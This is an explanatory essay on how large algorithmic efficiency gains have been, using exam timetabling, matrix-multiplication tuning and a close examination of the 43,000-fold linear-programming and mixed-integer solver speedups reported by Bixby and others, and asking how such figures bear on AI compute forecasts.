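# Algorithmic progress: how large the efficiency gains from better software are, and where complexity limits them

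## What counts as algorithmic progress, and what would limit it

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning an input into an answer. Algorithmic progress means finding a procedure that reaches the same result with less computation, so that the same computer gives the answer sooner. The best-known figure is a 43,000-fold speedup in linear programming software between 1988 and 2003. Forecasts of AI progress often cite it, since AI developers also keep finding ways to reach a given level of performance with less computation. How strongly such a figure supports a forecast depends on exactly what got faster and on which inputs.

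University exam timetabling illustrates most of the ideas involved. *Operational Research* (2023) defines the task as assigning exams to a limited number of timeslots and rooms so that no student has two at once. If we ignore the rooms, this is a colouring problem. Each exam is a point, and a line joins two points if any student sits both exams. The points must be coloured so that no line connects two of the same colour. Each colour is a timeslot, so using the fewest colours gives the shortest exam period. *Final Exam Scheduling at Bucknell University* (2025) traces this observation to Welsh and Powell in 1967.

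An instance is one particular input to the problem, in this case one university's exams and enrolments for one term. Its size, n, is the number of exams. Two instances of the same size can still differ a lot, and in the related problem of course scheduling, the details vary widely between universities, according to *Decomposition, Reformulation, and Diving in University Course Timetabling* (2009).

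### Running time and growth rates

The running time of an algorithm is the number of steps it takes, written as a function of n. Suppose the registrar's program begins by sorting the exams, putting those that clash most first. A simple sorting method might take 0.5(n² + n) steps, or 500,500 steps for 1,000 exams. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) uses this formula to explain the standard notation. Computer scientists drop the multiplier 0.5 and the smaller term and write O(n²), read "big-O of n squared". This means that, for large enough inputs, the number of steps stays below n² times some fixed number. The notation keeps the growth rate, which in this example means that doubling the number of exams roughly quadruples the work.

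Merge sort, a better method, splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way and merges the results. It takes O(n log n) steps. For 1,000 exams that is about 10,000 steps if the multiplier is 1, fifty times fewer than the simple method. For a million items it is about 25,000 times fewer. The same improvement produces both speedups, so a speedup from a better growth rate means little without the input size.

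Finding the fewest timeslots for a set of exams is far harder than sorting. The simplest method tries every way of assigning exams to slots. With 20 exams and ten slots there are 10²⁰ ways, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 3,000 years. Each extra exam multiplies the work by ten, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more exams in the same time. A better method works with sets of exams instead of whole timetables and takes on the order of n × 2ⁿ steps. For 20 exams that is about 21 million steps, which would take the same computer a fraction of a second. But the method is still exponential: each extra exam multiplies the work by a fixed factor, now about two. At 100 exams it takes more than 10³² steps, and the computer would need longer than the age of the universe.

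Big-O notation drops the constant factor, the multiplier such as the 0.5 above, but in practice that factor can determine which algorithm to use. Suppose one method needs 0.5n² steps and another needs 1,000n. The second has the better growth rate, but it takes fewer steps only above 2,000 exams, so a college with 600 would do better with the first. Sherry and Thompson give a famous example, the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm for multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) and its successors. These algorithms have better growth rates than the methods people use, but their constant factors are so large that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has implemented them.

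### Worst cases, P and NP

A running time normally describes the worst case, the input of a given size on which the algorithm is slowest. This gives a guarantee but can be badly misleading about ordinary use. In exam timetabling, for example, few chemistry students also take medieval history, so exams tend to form groups that clash with one another but hardly at all with the rest, and a program can exploit that. The worst case might be a pattern of clashes that has never occurred at any university.

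Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how hard their worst cases are. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. "Do these exams fit into ten slots without a clash?" is in NP, because a program can check a finished timetable by looking at each pair of exams that share a slot. No one knows whether this problem is also in P.

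A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all the others. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is NP-complete, and the exam question is one of these. Stephen Cook found the first example in 1971, the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. Richard Karp's 1972 paper gave a technique for proving that many other problems are NP-complete. Karp writes in *P Versus NP* that the class now has thousands of members from science, engineering and commerce. An efficient algorithm for any one of them would put all of NP into P. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

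Universities still publish exam timetables every term. If P and NP differ, NP-hardness rules out an algorithm that solves every instance exactly in polynomial time, but a registrar needs much less than that. One option is to accept a decent timetable that may not be the best possible. The registrar takes the exams in order, starting with those that have the most clashes, and puts each in the first slot where it fits. This is quick and never creates a clash, but it may use more slots than necessary. At Cedar Crest College in 1981, Mehta used a method of this general kind, built on the graph of clashes, to find schedules with few overlapping exams.

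Another way is to run a solver, a program built for a whole class of problems, on the actual instance. *Cornell University Uses Integer Programming to Optimize Final Exam Scheduling* (2024) describes an example. An integer program expresses a problem as linear equations and inequalities whose variables must be whole numbers. For exam scheduling, each pairing of exam and slot can have a variable that equals 1 if the exam is in that slot and 0 if it is not. If two exams clash, their variables for any one slot can add up to at most 1. The solver then searches for the best values. It may take exponential time on some instances and still finish quickly on the one at hand.

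These workarounds complicate the measurement of progress. A program that returns a slightly worse timetable in a tenth of the time has not produced the same result, so under a strict definition it is not evidence of algorithmic progress. Sherry and Thompson use the strict definition, counting only algorithms that guarantee the optimal answer. The registrar, who just needs a usable timetable soon, might reasonably count the faster program as progress too.

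For some problems, we can prove that the growth rate of the running time cannot be improved further. A lower bound is a proof that the running time of any algorithm for a problem must grow at least as fast as a stated rate. Sorting by comparisons has such a bound. A list of n exams can stand in n! different orders (n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and each comparison of two exams has two outcomes, so a program that makes k comparisons can tell apart at most 2ᵏ orders. To tell apart all n! orders, k must be at least log₂(n!), which grows like n log n. Merge sort already achieves that rate, so any remaining gains must come from the constant factor or the hardware. *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing* (2023) likewise points out that once someone has found an algorithm whose running time is proportional to n, little room for improvement remains.

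No one has proved anything nearly as tight for exam timetabling. Most lower bounds for NP-hard problems are conditional, meaning they hold only if some unproved hypothesis is true, and such hypotheses can turn out to be false. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved a prominent one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reported that the proof-checking program Lean confirmed a version of OpenAI's proof strong enough to refute the hypothesis.

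### Where software gains come from

Software can run faster because it has a better growth rate, a smaller constant factor, or code that fits the hardware better. Replacing the simple sort with merge sort improves the growth rate. If the registrar's program stores a table of clashes to avoid comparing the same two class lists repeatedly, the constant factor shrinks, but the growth rate may not change.

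Hardware fit is harder to see because the step count doesn't reflect it. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, an MIT lecture, Leiserson (2018) demonstrates hardware fit by multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on one 18-core machine. For n × n matrices, the textbook method takes 2n³ operations, or about 137 billion in this case. Leiserson starts with a plain Python program and improves it in stages.

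| Change to the program | Time (seconds) | Gain over previous version | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 21,042 | – | 1 |
| Rewritten in Java | 2,387 | 8.81 | 9 |
| Rewritten in C | 1,156 | 2.07 | 18 |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.50 | 118 |
| Compiler set to optimise | 54.6 | 3.25 | 385 |
| All 18 cores in use | 3.04 | 17.97 | 6,921 |
| Data handled in blocks | 1.79 | 1.70 | 11,772 |
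| Blocks divided recursively | 1.30 | 1.38 | 16,197 |
| Compiler uses vector instructions | 0.70 | 1.87 | 30,272 |
| Hand-written vector instructions and other tuning | 0.39 | 1.76 | 53,292 |

The row on loop order is the most instructive. The program has three nested loops, and any order of them gives the same answer from the same arithmetic, but the running time ranges from 178 to 3,057 seconds. A processor fetches data from main memory in contiguous blocks and keeps recent blocks in a small, fast store called the cache. In a good order, the program uses neighbouring numbers one after another, and only 1% of its requests miss the cache, compared with 15.4% in the worst order.

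The growth rate was n³ in every version, so none of the 53,292-fold gain came from improving it. Much of the gain came from the slow starting point, since the Python program ran at less than a thousandth of one per cent of the machine's peak speed. The final version reaches about 42% of the peak, so it could run at most 2.4 times faster with the same amount of arithmetic. Leiserson warns students not to expect such large gains elsewhere. This example is a good reason to check how efficient the original program was when assessing any large speedup.

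Whether tuning of this kind counts as algorithmic progress depends on the unit of measurement. The first few programs in the table perform the same number of arithmetic operations but take very different amounts of time on a fixed machine. *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) treats new algorithms and better-engineered software as separate sources of performance. Timing an old program against a new one measures their combined effect.

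### Splitting a speedup between hardware and software

Over a decade or two the computers improve along with the programs, and the two contributions multiply. The time a job takes is the number of steps divided by the number of steps the machine performs per second. If the old program takes W₀ steps on a machine with speed S₀, and the new one takes W₁ steps on a machine with speed S₁, then

total speedup = (W₀ / W₁) × (S₁ / S₀).

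The first bracket is the software factor and the second is the hardware factor. If the timetable used to take 200 minutes, a computer ten times faster cuts that to 20 minutes, and a program that needs a twentieth of the steps cuts the 20 minutes to one. The factors multiply to give a 200-fold gain because the better program saves the same share of whatever time the faster machine leaves. Dividing the gain between software and hardware requires logarithms, which add. Measured this way, software contributed about 57% of the gain in this example and hardware 43%.

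Real measurements are messier than the formula. Leiserson's step from one core to 18 sped up the program by a factor of 18 on that machine, but would give no speedup on a single-core computer. Comparing the old and new programs on the new machine can therefore give a larger software factor than comparing them on the old one. The software factor also changes with the instance, as it did for sorting.

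### Effective compute

AI forecasters extend the same multiplication. In AI the fixed result is a level of performance, for example the accuracy that AlexNet, an influential image-recognition program, reached in 2012 on the ImageNet collection of pictures. Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers can train a system to that level with less computation. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, put the recent trends at roughly

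- 1.5× a year for hardware, in computation per dollar,
- 2.5× a year for spending on hardware,
- 3× a year for algorithmic efficiency.

The product is 11.25, which they round down to about tenfold a year. They call this the growth of effective compute, which counts both the actual hardware and the extra machines that the old methods would have needed to do the same work.

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 45% of that growth, more than either of the other factors. A steady 3× a year compounds to a factor of 59,000 over ten years, so a forecast that assumes the trend continues would differ by that factor from one that assumes it stops. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also gives 3× a year for language models, but says that the evidence cannot rule out anything from 2× to 6×, which over a decade would compound to between about 1,000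 and 60 million. Multiplying the factors also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, which may not hold, as the sorting example shows.

Any forecast of this kind thus rests on how large the gains from algorithms have really been, and on what could stop them. There are several candidates for the latter:

- Lower bounds may show that the best known algorithm for a problem is already close to the best possible.
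- Developers may run short of good data to train on.
- Physical constraints, such as the time it takes to move data between memory and processor, may come to outweigh any saving in arithmetic.
- New ideas may become more expensive to find, so that each further gain takes more researchers and larger experiments than the last.

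## The 43,000-fold speedup in linear programming

A linear program (LP) is the problem of minimising or maximising a linear quantity, such as total cost, under linear constraints. Companies solve LPs to plan production, blend petrol and assign aircraft to routes. The 43,000-fold figure for LP software comes from *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). PCAST wrote that in many areas the gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Others have repeated the passage, and *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes most of it.

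PCAST took its example from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation researcher in Berlin. With the computers and LP algorithms of 1988, a benchmark production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve. In 2003 it took about a minute, 43 million times faster. Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 to processors and about 43,000 to algorithms. He also gave an algorithmic speedup of 30,000 for mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers.

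### The test behind the figure

Grötschel (2014) credits much of the information in his lecture *Solving Linear and Integer Programs* to Robert Bixby, the founder of CPLEX and Gurobi, two companies that sell solvers under those names. PCAST's numbers match those from a test that Bixby (2017) describes in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*. He solved a model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables using successive versions of CPLEX on the same computer, a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4. An older set of Bixby's slides, *Solving Linear and Integer Programs*, includes the time for another version, CPLEX 8.0.

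| Version | Year | Time to solve | Speedup over CPLEX 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.0 | 1988 | 29.8 days | 1 |
| CPLEX 5.0 | 1997 | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| CPLEX 8.0 | 2002 | 86.7 seconds | 29,700 |
| CPLEX 9.0 | 2003 | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

Bixby started the CPLEX 1.0 run on 13 November 2002. It took 29.8 days, or about 2.57 million seconds. Dividing that by 59.1 seconds gives a speedup of roughly 43,500 times. Every run used the same computer, so the whole speedup comes from software.

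The 82 years appears to be an extrapolation. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000, to allow for a slower computer in 1988, gives 29,800 days, or just under 82 years. This figure is only as reliable as the assumed hardware factor. Bixby's own estimate of that factor for 1988 to 2004 is 1,600, which would give 130 years. Lustig, in *Progress in Linear and Integer Programming and Emergence of Constraint Programming*, puts it at 800 for simplex methods, which would give 65 years.

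The extrapolation also assumes that a computer of the time could have held the model in memory. Storing one eight-byte number for each variable takes 12.7 megabytes, about twenty times the memory of the IBM PC in a 1986 comparison of LP programs described in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012). The combined factor of 43 million is therefore calculated for a run that nobody made, unlike the software factor of 43,500, which was measured.

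### A linear program with two variables

Grötschel's lecture has a small example about the cheapest adequate diet. Let x be the amount of potatoes and y the amount of beans, each costing 1 per unit. With made-up nutritional values, the problem is to

- minimise x + y, the total cost,
- subject to 2x + y ≥ 3, for enough protein,
- and x + 2y ≥ 3, for enough carbohydrate,
- with x and y at least 0.

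If we plot each diet as a point on a graph, every constraint rules out the points on one side of a straight line. The remaining region has corners at (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3). Because the cost is linear, one of the corners must be a cheapest diet. The diets at these corners cost 3, 2 and 3, so the cheapest is one unit of each food.

With two variables, we can check every corner, but a model with 1.5 million variables has far too many. LP algorithms differ in how they avoid checking most of them.

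### The simplex method and its dual

George Dantzig invented the simplex method in 1947. The method starts at a corner, moves along an edge to a better neighbouring corner, and stops when no neighbour is better. In the diet problem, it might start at (3, 0), which costs 3, and move to (1, 1), which costs 2. The next corner costs 3, so the method stops at (1, 1). The region has no dents, so a corner that is better than all its neighbours is also better than every other point.

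Dantzig's version is now known as the primal simplex method, because every LP has a partner called its dual. Here the dual is the problem of someone selling protein and carbohydrate as pills, at prices p and q per unit. A unit of potatoes contains two units of protein and one of carbohydrate, so nobody will buy the pills instead of potatoes unless 2p + q ≤ 1. For beans the condition is p + 2q ≤ 1. The seller wants to maximise 3p + 3q, the price of the nutrients a person needs.

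Any prices that satisfy both conditions give a lower bound on the cost of an adequate diet, because food never costs less than the nutrients in it. At p = q = 1/3 the bound is 2. The diet at (1, 1) costs 2, so it is the cheapest.

The dual simplex method, which C. E. Lemke published in 1954, moves between corners of the dual problem. In terms of the original problem, it starts with a diet that is too cheap to be adequate and raises the cost until the diet is adequate. In this example, it could go from no food to 1.5 units of potatoes, which cost 1.5 but provide too little carbohydrate, and then to one unit of each food.

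For decades, solvers used the dual method almost entirely to re-solve LPs inside searches for whole-number solutions. Bixby (2022), in *Linear Programming*, recounts how an airline's model changed that in the late 1980s. The model assigned aircraft types to flights and had 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables. CPLEX 1.0 ran for seven hours on a Cray supercomputer without finding a corner to start from. The problem was degenerate, because so many constraints met at the same corner that the method could take many steps without leaving it. Bixby guessed correctly that the dual problem would be less degenerate.

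He later timed several methods on this model, using CPLEX 3.0 on one workstation. The primal simplex method took 27,765 seconds and the dual took 2,440. A better rule for choosing edges cut the dual's time to 273 seconds, so the two changes together made the program about 100 times faster on this model. The ordinary rule picks the edge with the fastest improvement per unit of the variable that changes, so its choice depends on the units used, such as whether beans are measured in grams or tonnes. The "steepest-edge" rule measures improvement per unit of distance along the edge. It takes more work per step but can save many steps. According to Grötschel (2024), in *Optimization and OR*, the dual simplex method is now the most frequently used LP solver.

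### Barrier methods

A barrier method, also called an interior-point method, travels through the middle of the region instead of around its edges. It adds a penalty to the cost that grows without limit near any constraint, then gradually reduces the penalty. In the diet problem it would minimise

x + y − μ[ln(2x + y − 3) + ln(x + 2y − 3) + ln x + ln y],

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. With μ = 1 the minimum is at about (2.62, 2.62), well inside the region. With μ = 0.1 it is at (1.11, 1.11), and with μ = 0.01 at (1.01, 1.01). As μ approaches zero, the point approaches the true answer at (1, 1).

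Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 paper revived research on LPs by presenting a method of this kind that was guaranteed to run in polynomial time. The versions in commercial solvers work on the primal and dual problems together. They take few steps, but each step takes a lot of computation. In a 1989 crew-scheduling project for American Airlines, a barrier program needed 31 steps on a subproblem with 45,083 variables. CPLEX's simplex method needed 648 steps on a later subproblem with 6,825 variables, despite a good starting point.

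Barrier methods end close to a corner, so solvers usually add a "crossover" step that moves to an exact corner. The barrier computation can be split across many processor cores, which nobody had managed to do well for simplex methods by 2012. Bixby's 2012 history reports that this advantage increasingly made barrier methods the fastest on large LPs.

### Presolve and sparse linear algebra

Some of the gains apply whichever method the solver uses. Presolve, for example, simplifies the model before the main algorithm starts. If the diet also had to include exactly one unit of rice, presolve would replace the rice variable with 1 throughout the model and delete the constraint. A program called Whizard already did this well around 1980, before the speedup's 1988 starting point, and Bixby leaves presolve out of his list of the most important advances of the years around 1990.

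That list includes much better linear algebra. Each simplex step solves systems of equations with one equation per constraint, and nearly all the coefficients are zero. In the airline model, only 101,377 of almost 30 million are nonzero. A program that ignored this would need on the order of 401,640², or 160 billion, operations for a single step on the production-planning model, even with the equations already in a convenient form. Good sparse code stores and computes with only the nonzero numbers, which saves more work as the model gets larger.

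For barrier methods, the order in which the program eliminates variables determines how many of the zeros remain. In the 1990s, during a joint project with the computer maker SGI, a better ordering reduced the amount of computation and made CPLEX's barrier solver three to four times faster. The new solver was about 40 times as fast as its IBM rival, but SGI's latest hardware contributed a factor of three to four and running on eight processors a factor of four to five, without reducing the computation further.

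In the 2015 version of *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, Bixby adds beside the results: "The algorithm: Dantzig's primal simplex algorithm!" The exclamation mark only makes sense if he means both the 1988 and 2003 runs. If so, the whole 43,500-fold speedup on this model came from a better implementation of a method from 1947, and none of it from switching to the dual simplex or a barrier method.

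### The average speedup

Bixby also measured progress on hundreds of models, reporting the results in *Solving Real-World Linear Programs* (2002) and updating them in 2004. In the 2002 paper's conclusion, quoted in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), he credits algorithms and machines with speeding up solving by three orders of magnitude each. Together, those gains would cut the time to solve a model from a year to about half a minute.

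Between 1988 and 2004, the updated average speedup was 3,300-fold from algorithms and 1,600-fold from machines, or 5.28 million-fold in total. (The 2012 paper prints the multiplication as 3,300 × 2,000, but the total requires 1,600.) The 43,000-fold speedup for the production-planning model is about 13 times the average for algorithms.

The largest single test behind the average used 680 real LPs. Bixby ran two methods on each LP, divided one running time by the other, and took the geometric mean of the 680 ratios. The geometric mean keeps a few very large speedups from dominating the result. For ratios of 1 and 10,000, it is 100, while the ordinary average is about 5,000. To cover the whole period, he combined several tests of this kind.

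These averages support PCAST's claim much less strongly than the single model does. On the single model, algorithms gave a 43,000-fold speedup and processors a 1,000-fold speedup, so algorithms account for 61% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. On average, the speedups were 3,300-fold and 1,600-fold, so algorithms account for 52%.

Bixby acknowledges that the 3,300 figure comes from comparing the old primal simplex method with whichever of the three modern methods was fastest on each model. A user doesn't know beforehand which method will be fastest. Running all three side by side until one finishes takes three times as much computation as running only the fastest, so for that user the average reduction in computation is closer to 1,100-fold.

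Lustig, who worked at the software company ILOG and drew on Bixby's material, reports an average 2,360-fold speedup from algorithms. He also reports that the best of the three modern methods is on average 7.5 times faster than the modern primal simplex method. Because these averages are geometric means, we can divide the first by the second, which implies that the primal simplex method itself must have become roughly 315 times faster. Most of the average gain therefore also came from improving the old method, which fits Bixby's remark about the production-planning model.

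Bixby stopped any run after four days. If he counted stopped runs as taking the full time limit, as he did in a later test of mixed-integer programs, the average understates the speedup, because the old software needed more than four days on some models. The production-planning model, which took 29.8 days with CPLEX 1.0, would have been one of them.

### How the size of the model affects the factor

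Lustig also timed CPLEX on a family of military airlift models that differ mainly in the number of time periods they cover, so the comparison is close to a controlled experiment on the effect of model size.

| Model | Constraints | CPLEX 1.0, 1988 (seconds) | CPLEX 8.0, 2002 (seconds) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDS-02 | 2,953 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| PDS-10 | 16,558 | 208.9 | 2.6 | 80 |
| PDS-20 | 33,874 | 5,268.8 | 20.9 | 247 |
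| PDS-40 | 66,844 | 58,920.3 | 79.3 | 743 |
| PDS-70 | 114,944 | 335,292.1 | 197.8 | 1,695 |

The same pair of programs gives a speedup of 4 or 1,695, depending on the model. Lustig describes the running time as growing quadratically for the old version and linearly for the new one. Between PDS-20 and PDS-70, it grows faster than that for both, roughly as the number of periods to the power 3.3 with CPLEX 1.0 and 1.8 with CPLEX 8.0. The gap between the two versions widens as the models get larger, as it does between a simple sort and merge sort.

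The production-planning model has 3.5 times as many constraints as PDS-70. If the trend from PDS-20 to PDS-70 continued to that size, the speedup would be about 12,000. CPLEX 8.0 achieved a speedup of 29,700 on the production-planning model. The comparison is rough because the production-planning model is a different kind of model, but size alone could explain a large part of the 43,000-fold speedup.

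No single problem size is the correct one for measuring the speedup. People who solve small LPs gained very little from these improvements on top of what faster computers gave them, but the solution time for a model with 400,000 constraints fell from a month to a minute, which made new kinds of planning practical. We can infer little about software in general from the speedup on the large model, and a speaker who needs one example for a talk has good reason to choose a striking one.

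### How far to trust the measurement

Bixby co-founded CPLEX in 1988 and later founded Gurobi, so he had a commercial interest in showing that solvers had improved. Lustig's employer sold CPLEX, and his job title included "Optimization Evangelist". Grötschel had no such product to sell, but his lecture relies on Bixby's slides. The figure in the PCAST report therefore seems to come from Bixby's test of his own company's software, and the many later sources that repeat it add no new evidence.

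This is a reason to be more cautious about the choice of model than about the timings. Running every version on the same computer is a sound method, and any measurement error would be small compared with a 30-day run. Bixby also published the much lower average.

The starting point is more questionable. PCAST described it as the LP algorithms of the day, but the test used CPLEX 1.0, the first release from a new company. Programs for personal computers were then well behind those for mainframes. In the 1986 comparison, a PC program called LINDO was 166 times slower than IBM's mainframe solver. Bixby estimates that the mainframe was only about 15 times faster than the PC, so the remaining factor of 11 came from software. CPLEX 1.0 may have been much better than LINDO, but if it was at all less efficient than the best mainframe programs, part of the 43,500-fold speedup came from catching up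 with them.

This rate of improvement did not continue after 2004. A factor of 43,500 in 15 years means that the software doubled in speed every year, and at that rate it would have become another 10,000 times faster between 2004 and 2017. Instead, Bixby wrote in his 2017 slides that there had been "little progress since 2004" in LP algorithms, and in his 2022 update he added only a threefold gain on large models after about 2015. The slowdown doesn't prove that LP software had reached a limit. In the mid-1980s, after nearly 40 years of work on the simplex method, specialists generally felt that it could not be improved much further, but the largest gains came in the next two decades.

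## Old and new programs run on the same machines

LP software improved little after 2004, but solvers for mixed-integer programs (MIPs) kept getting faster. The evidence for MIPs also covers much more than one production-planning model. Researchers have run old and new solvers on hundreds or thousands of models, using the same hardware. These reruns measure software gains more directly than any other method, but the measured gain still depends heavily on which models are tested and how the tester counts those the old software couldn't solve.

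### How MIP solvers work

Suppose the diet problem now requires 4 units of each nutrient instead of 3, and the shop sells potatoes and beans only in whole bags. The task is to

- minimise x + y, the total cost,
- subject to 2x + y ≥ 4 and x + 2y ≥ 4,
- with x and y whole numbers of at least 0.

A solver starts by dropping the whole-number condition and solving the LP that remains, called the relaxation. The cheapest diet is then 4/3 bags of each food and costs about 2.67. Nobody can buy 4/3 of a bag, but this result proves that no whole-number diet costs less.

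Since x must be a whole number, branch-and-bound then splits the problem into two LPs, one with x ≤ 1 and one with x ≥ 2, and solves each. With x ≤ 1, the cheapest diet is (1, 2), which costs 3 and is already in whole numbers. With x ≥ 2, the lowest cost is also 3, so that branch can't contain anything cheaper and the search ends. In a real model, most of these LPs have fractional answers, so the solver has to split them again. The tree of subproblems, or nodes, can grow exponentially, though the bounds let the solver discard many branches early.

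Cutting planes reduce the need to branch. Adding the two constraints gives 3x + 3y ≥ 8, so x + y is at least 2.67. If x and y are whole numbers, their sum is too, so it must be at least 3. The solver can add x + y ≥ 3 to the LP, which excludes the fractional answer without excluding any whole-number diet. The cheapest corners are now (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the simplex method finds one of them without branching.

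Modern solvers combine the two techniques. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also lists presolve and heuristics; a heuristic that finds a good solution early lets the solver discard more branches. In Bixby's example from supply-chain scheduling, CPLEX 5.0 (1997) took 58 minutes and 489,870 nodes to solve one model. CPLEX 11.0 (2007) added 215 cuts and solved it in 0.63 seconds with 12 nodes. Whichever computers he used, a faster machine would not have reduced the number of nodes.

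### Twelve versions of CPLEX

In late 2007, Bixby ran 12 versions of CPLEX, from 1.2 (1991) to 11.0 (2007), on a bank of identical computers. According to his 2017 slides, he used 1,852 models from real applications, after removing duplicates, 559 easy models and 22 whose LPs were too hard. He stopped each run after 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. He took the geometric mean of the speedups between each pair of consecutive versions, then multiplied the 11 means to get 29,530. This is presumably the source of PCAST's figure of 30,000 for MIPs.

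The largest single speedup, more than tenfold, came with CPLEX 6.5 in 1998. Very little of the mathematics behind it was new. Gomory had published his cutting planes around 1960, and in the 1980s two groups modified commercial solvers to show that cuts and presolve could solve real models that had seemed intractable. Bixby recounts that the companies selling solvers made almost no use of this work until his team set out to add as much of it as possible. Gomory's mixed-integer cuts were the oldest kind, yet in a later test by Bixby and Rothberg, described by Huang and colleagues, turning them off slowed the solver more than turning off any other kind of cut.

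A record of software releases can show a sudden gain in a year when little was discovered, because a company may be drawing on a backlog of thirty years' research. The company can use up that backlog only once, so extrapolating from the gain can overstate future progress.

The 29,530 figure should be treated with more care than it usually is, because a direct comparison of CPLEX 1.2 and 11.0 found an average speedup of only 67.9-fold. Lodi made this comparison, which is cited in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, by Koch and colleagues, and calculated the average over 1,734 models. The comparison has the same time limit and the same count of 1,852 models as the 29,530 figure, so it almost certainly draws on the same runs. The old version solved 15.0% of the models and the new one 67.1%.

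That is less than 1/400 of Bixby's figure. On a fixed set of models, multiplying the version-to-version averages would give the same answer as comparing the first version with the last, because the times in between cancel out. Bixby's set was not fixed, because in each comparison he left out the models that neither version could solve. Here is a made-up example with a time limit of 1,000 seconds:

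| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Model B | unsolved | unsolved | 10 s |

From version 1 to version 2, only model A counts, and its speedup is 100. From version 2 to version 3, model A's speedup is 1, meaning no change, and model B's is 100, because its time falls from the limit of 1,000 seconds to 10 seconds. The geometric mean of the two is 10. Bixby's method multiplies the results of the two steps, 100 and 10, to get a total speedup of 1,000. The direct method compares version 1 with version 3 and gets a speedup of 100 for each model, so the average is also 100.

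The direct figure is too low if version 1 would have needed far more than 1,000 seconds for model B. The chained figure rests on the assumption that model B, like model A, became 100 times faster between versions 1 and 2, which nobody observed. That assumption may well be false for real MIPs, because a model enters the comparison when a new version manages to solve it, and that version is likely to have brought an unusually large speedup for that model.

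*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) calls the estimate conservative because the time limit makes the older solvers look better than they are. This is true for any single pair of versions, but it holds for the whole chain only if the missing models improved about as much as the others. The true average for all 1,852 models is probably well above 68, but these runs can't establish that it is near 29,530.

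Gurobi's first release, in 2009, was about as fast as CPLEX 11.0 on a four-core machine. According to Bixby, the releases from 1.0 to 7.0 brought a further 43.2-fold gain, for a total speedup of about 1.3 million-fold since 1991, or an average of 1.8-fold a year. In 2012 he put the gain from Gurobi 1.0 to 5.0 at 16.2-fold, but in 2017 he put it at 9.3-fold.

### The best solvers of 2001 and 2020

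Koch and colleagues compared the two ends of a twenty-year period directly, which avoided chaining. The old solvers were CPLEX 7.0, Xpress 14.10 and, for LPs only, MOSEK 3, all released between 2000 and 2003. The new ones were recent versions of these solvers, plus Gurobi 9.0 and, for LPs, COPT. For each model, they kept the fastest old time and the fastest new one. All the solvers ran on the same eight-core desktop computer, with a limit of 24 hours for the old ones.

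On the models that both the old and new solvers could solve, software made LPs about 9 times faster and MIPs about 50 times faster. Unchanged old code ran about 20 times faster on the new desktop than on an 870 MHz Pentium III, which gives an estimate of the hardware gain. Multiplying the software and hardware gains gives total speedups of about 180 for LPs and 1,000 for MIPs. On a logarithmic scale, software contributed 42% of the gain for LPs and 57% for MIPs.

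The LP result fits Bixby's remark about the slowdown. A ninefold speedup in twenty years is about 12% a year, while his average speedup of 3,300 times between 1988 and 2004 is about 66% a year. Some of the ninefold speedup also came from hardware, because the new solvers could use up to eight cores and the old ones mostly ran on one.

For MIPs, the factor of 50 over two decades seems low next to Gurobi's 43-fold gain in less than half that time. One reason is that Koch and colleagues took the best of the old solvers for each model, which is a tougher baseline than a single product. Another is that their average covers only the 105 of 339 MIPs that both old and new solvers could solve. The 240 models in MIPLIB 2017, the most recent collection, include 149 that no old solver could finish in a day on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for these.

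Koch and colleagues do not report an 830-fold speedup, the result of dividing a day by 104 seconds. To show why, they calculate the apparent speedup on MIPLIB 2017 under different rules for failed runs. Some benchmarks penalize a failure by recording it as ten or a hundred times the time limit.

| Time limit | Failures count as the limit | Failures count as 10 × the limit | Failures count as 100 × the limit |
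|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

The same solvers on the same models can give speedups from 37-fold to 8,125-fold. Koch and colleagues therefore report the 50-fold speedup and the 149 newly solvable models separately, which seems right.

The old solvers' failures also suggest that faster hardware could not have replaced better algorithms. Only 14 models took the old solvers between 2 and 24 hours, so a computer 12 times faster would have brought only those within a two-hour limit and left the other hard models unsolved. Most of the modern techniques work by reducing the number of nodes searched, which can shrink an exponentially large search to a very small one. On one older model, bell5, the old solvers needed 687,056 nodes and the new ones needed 915.

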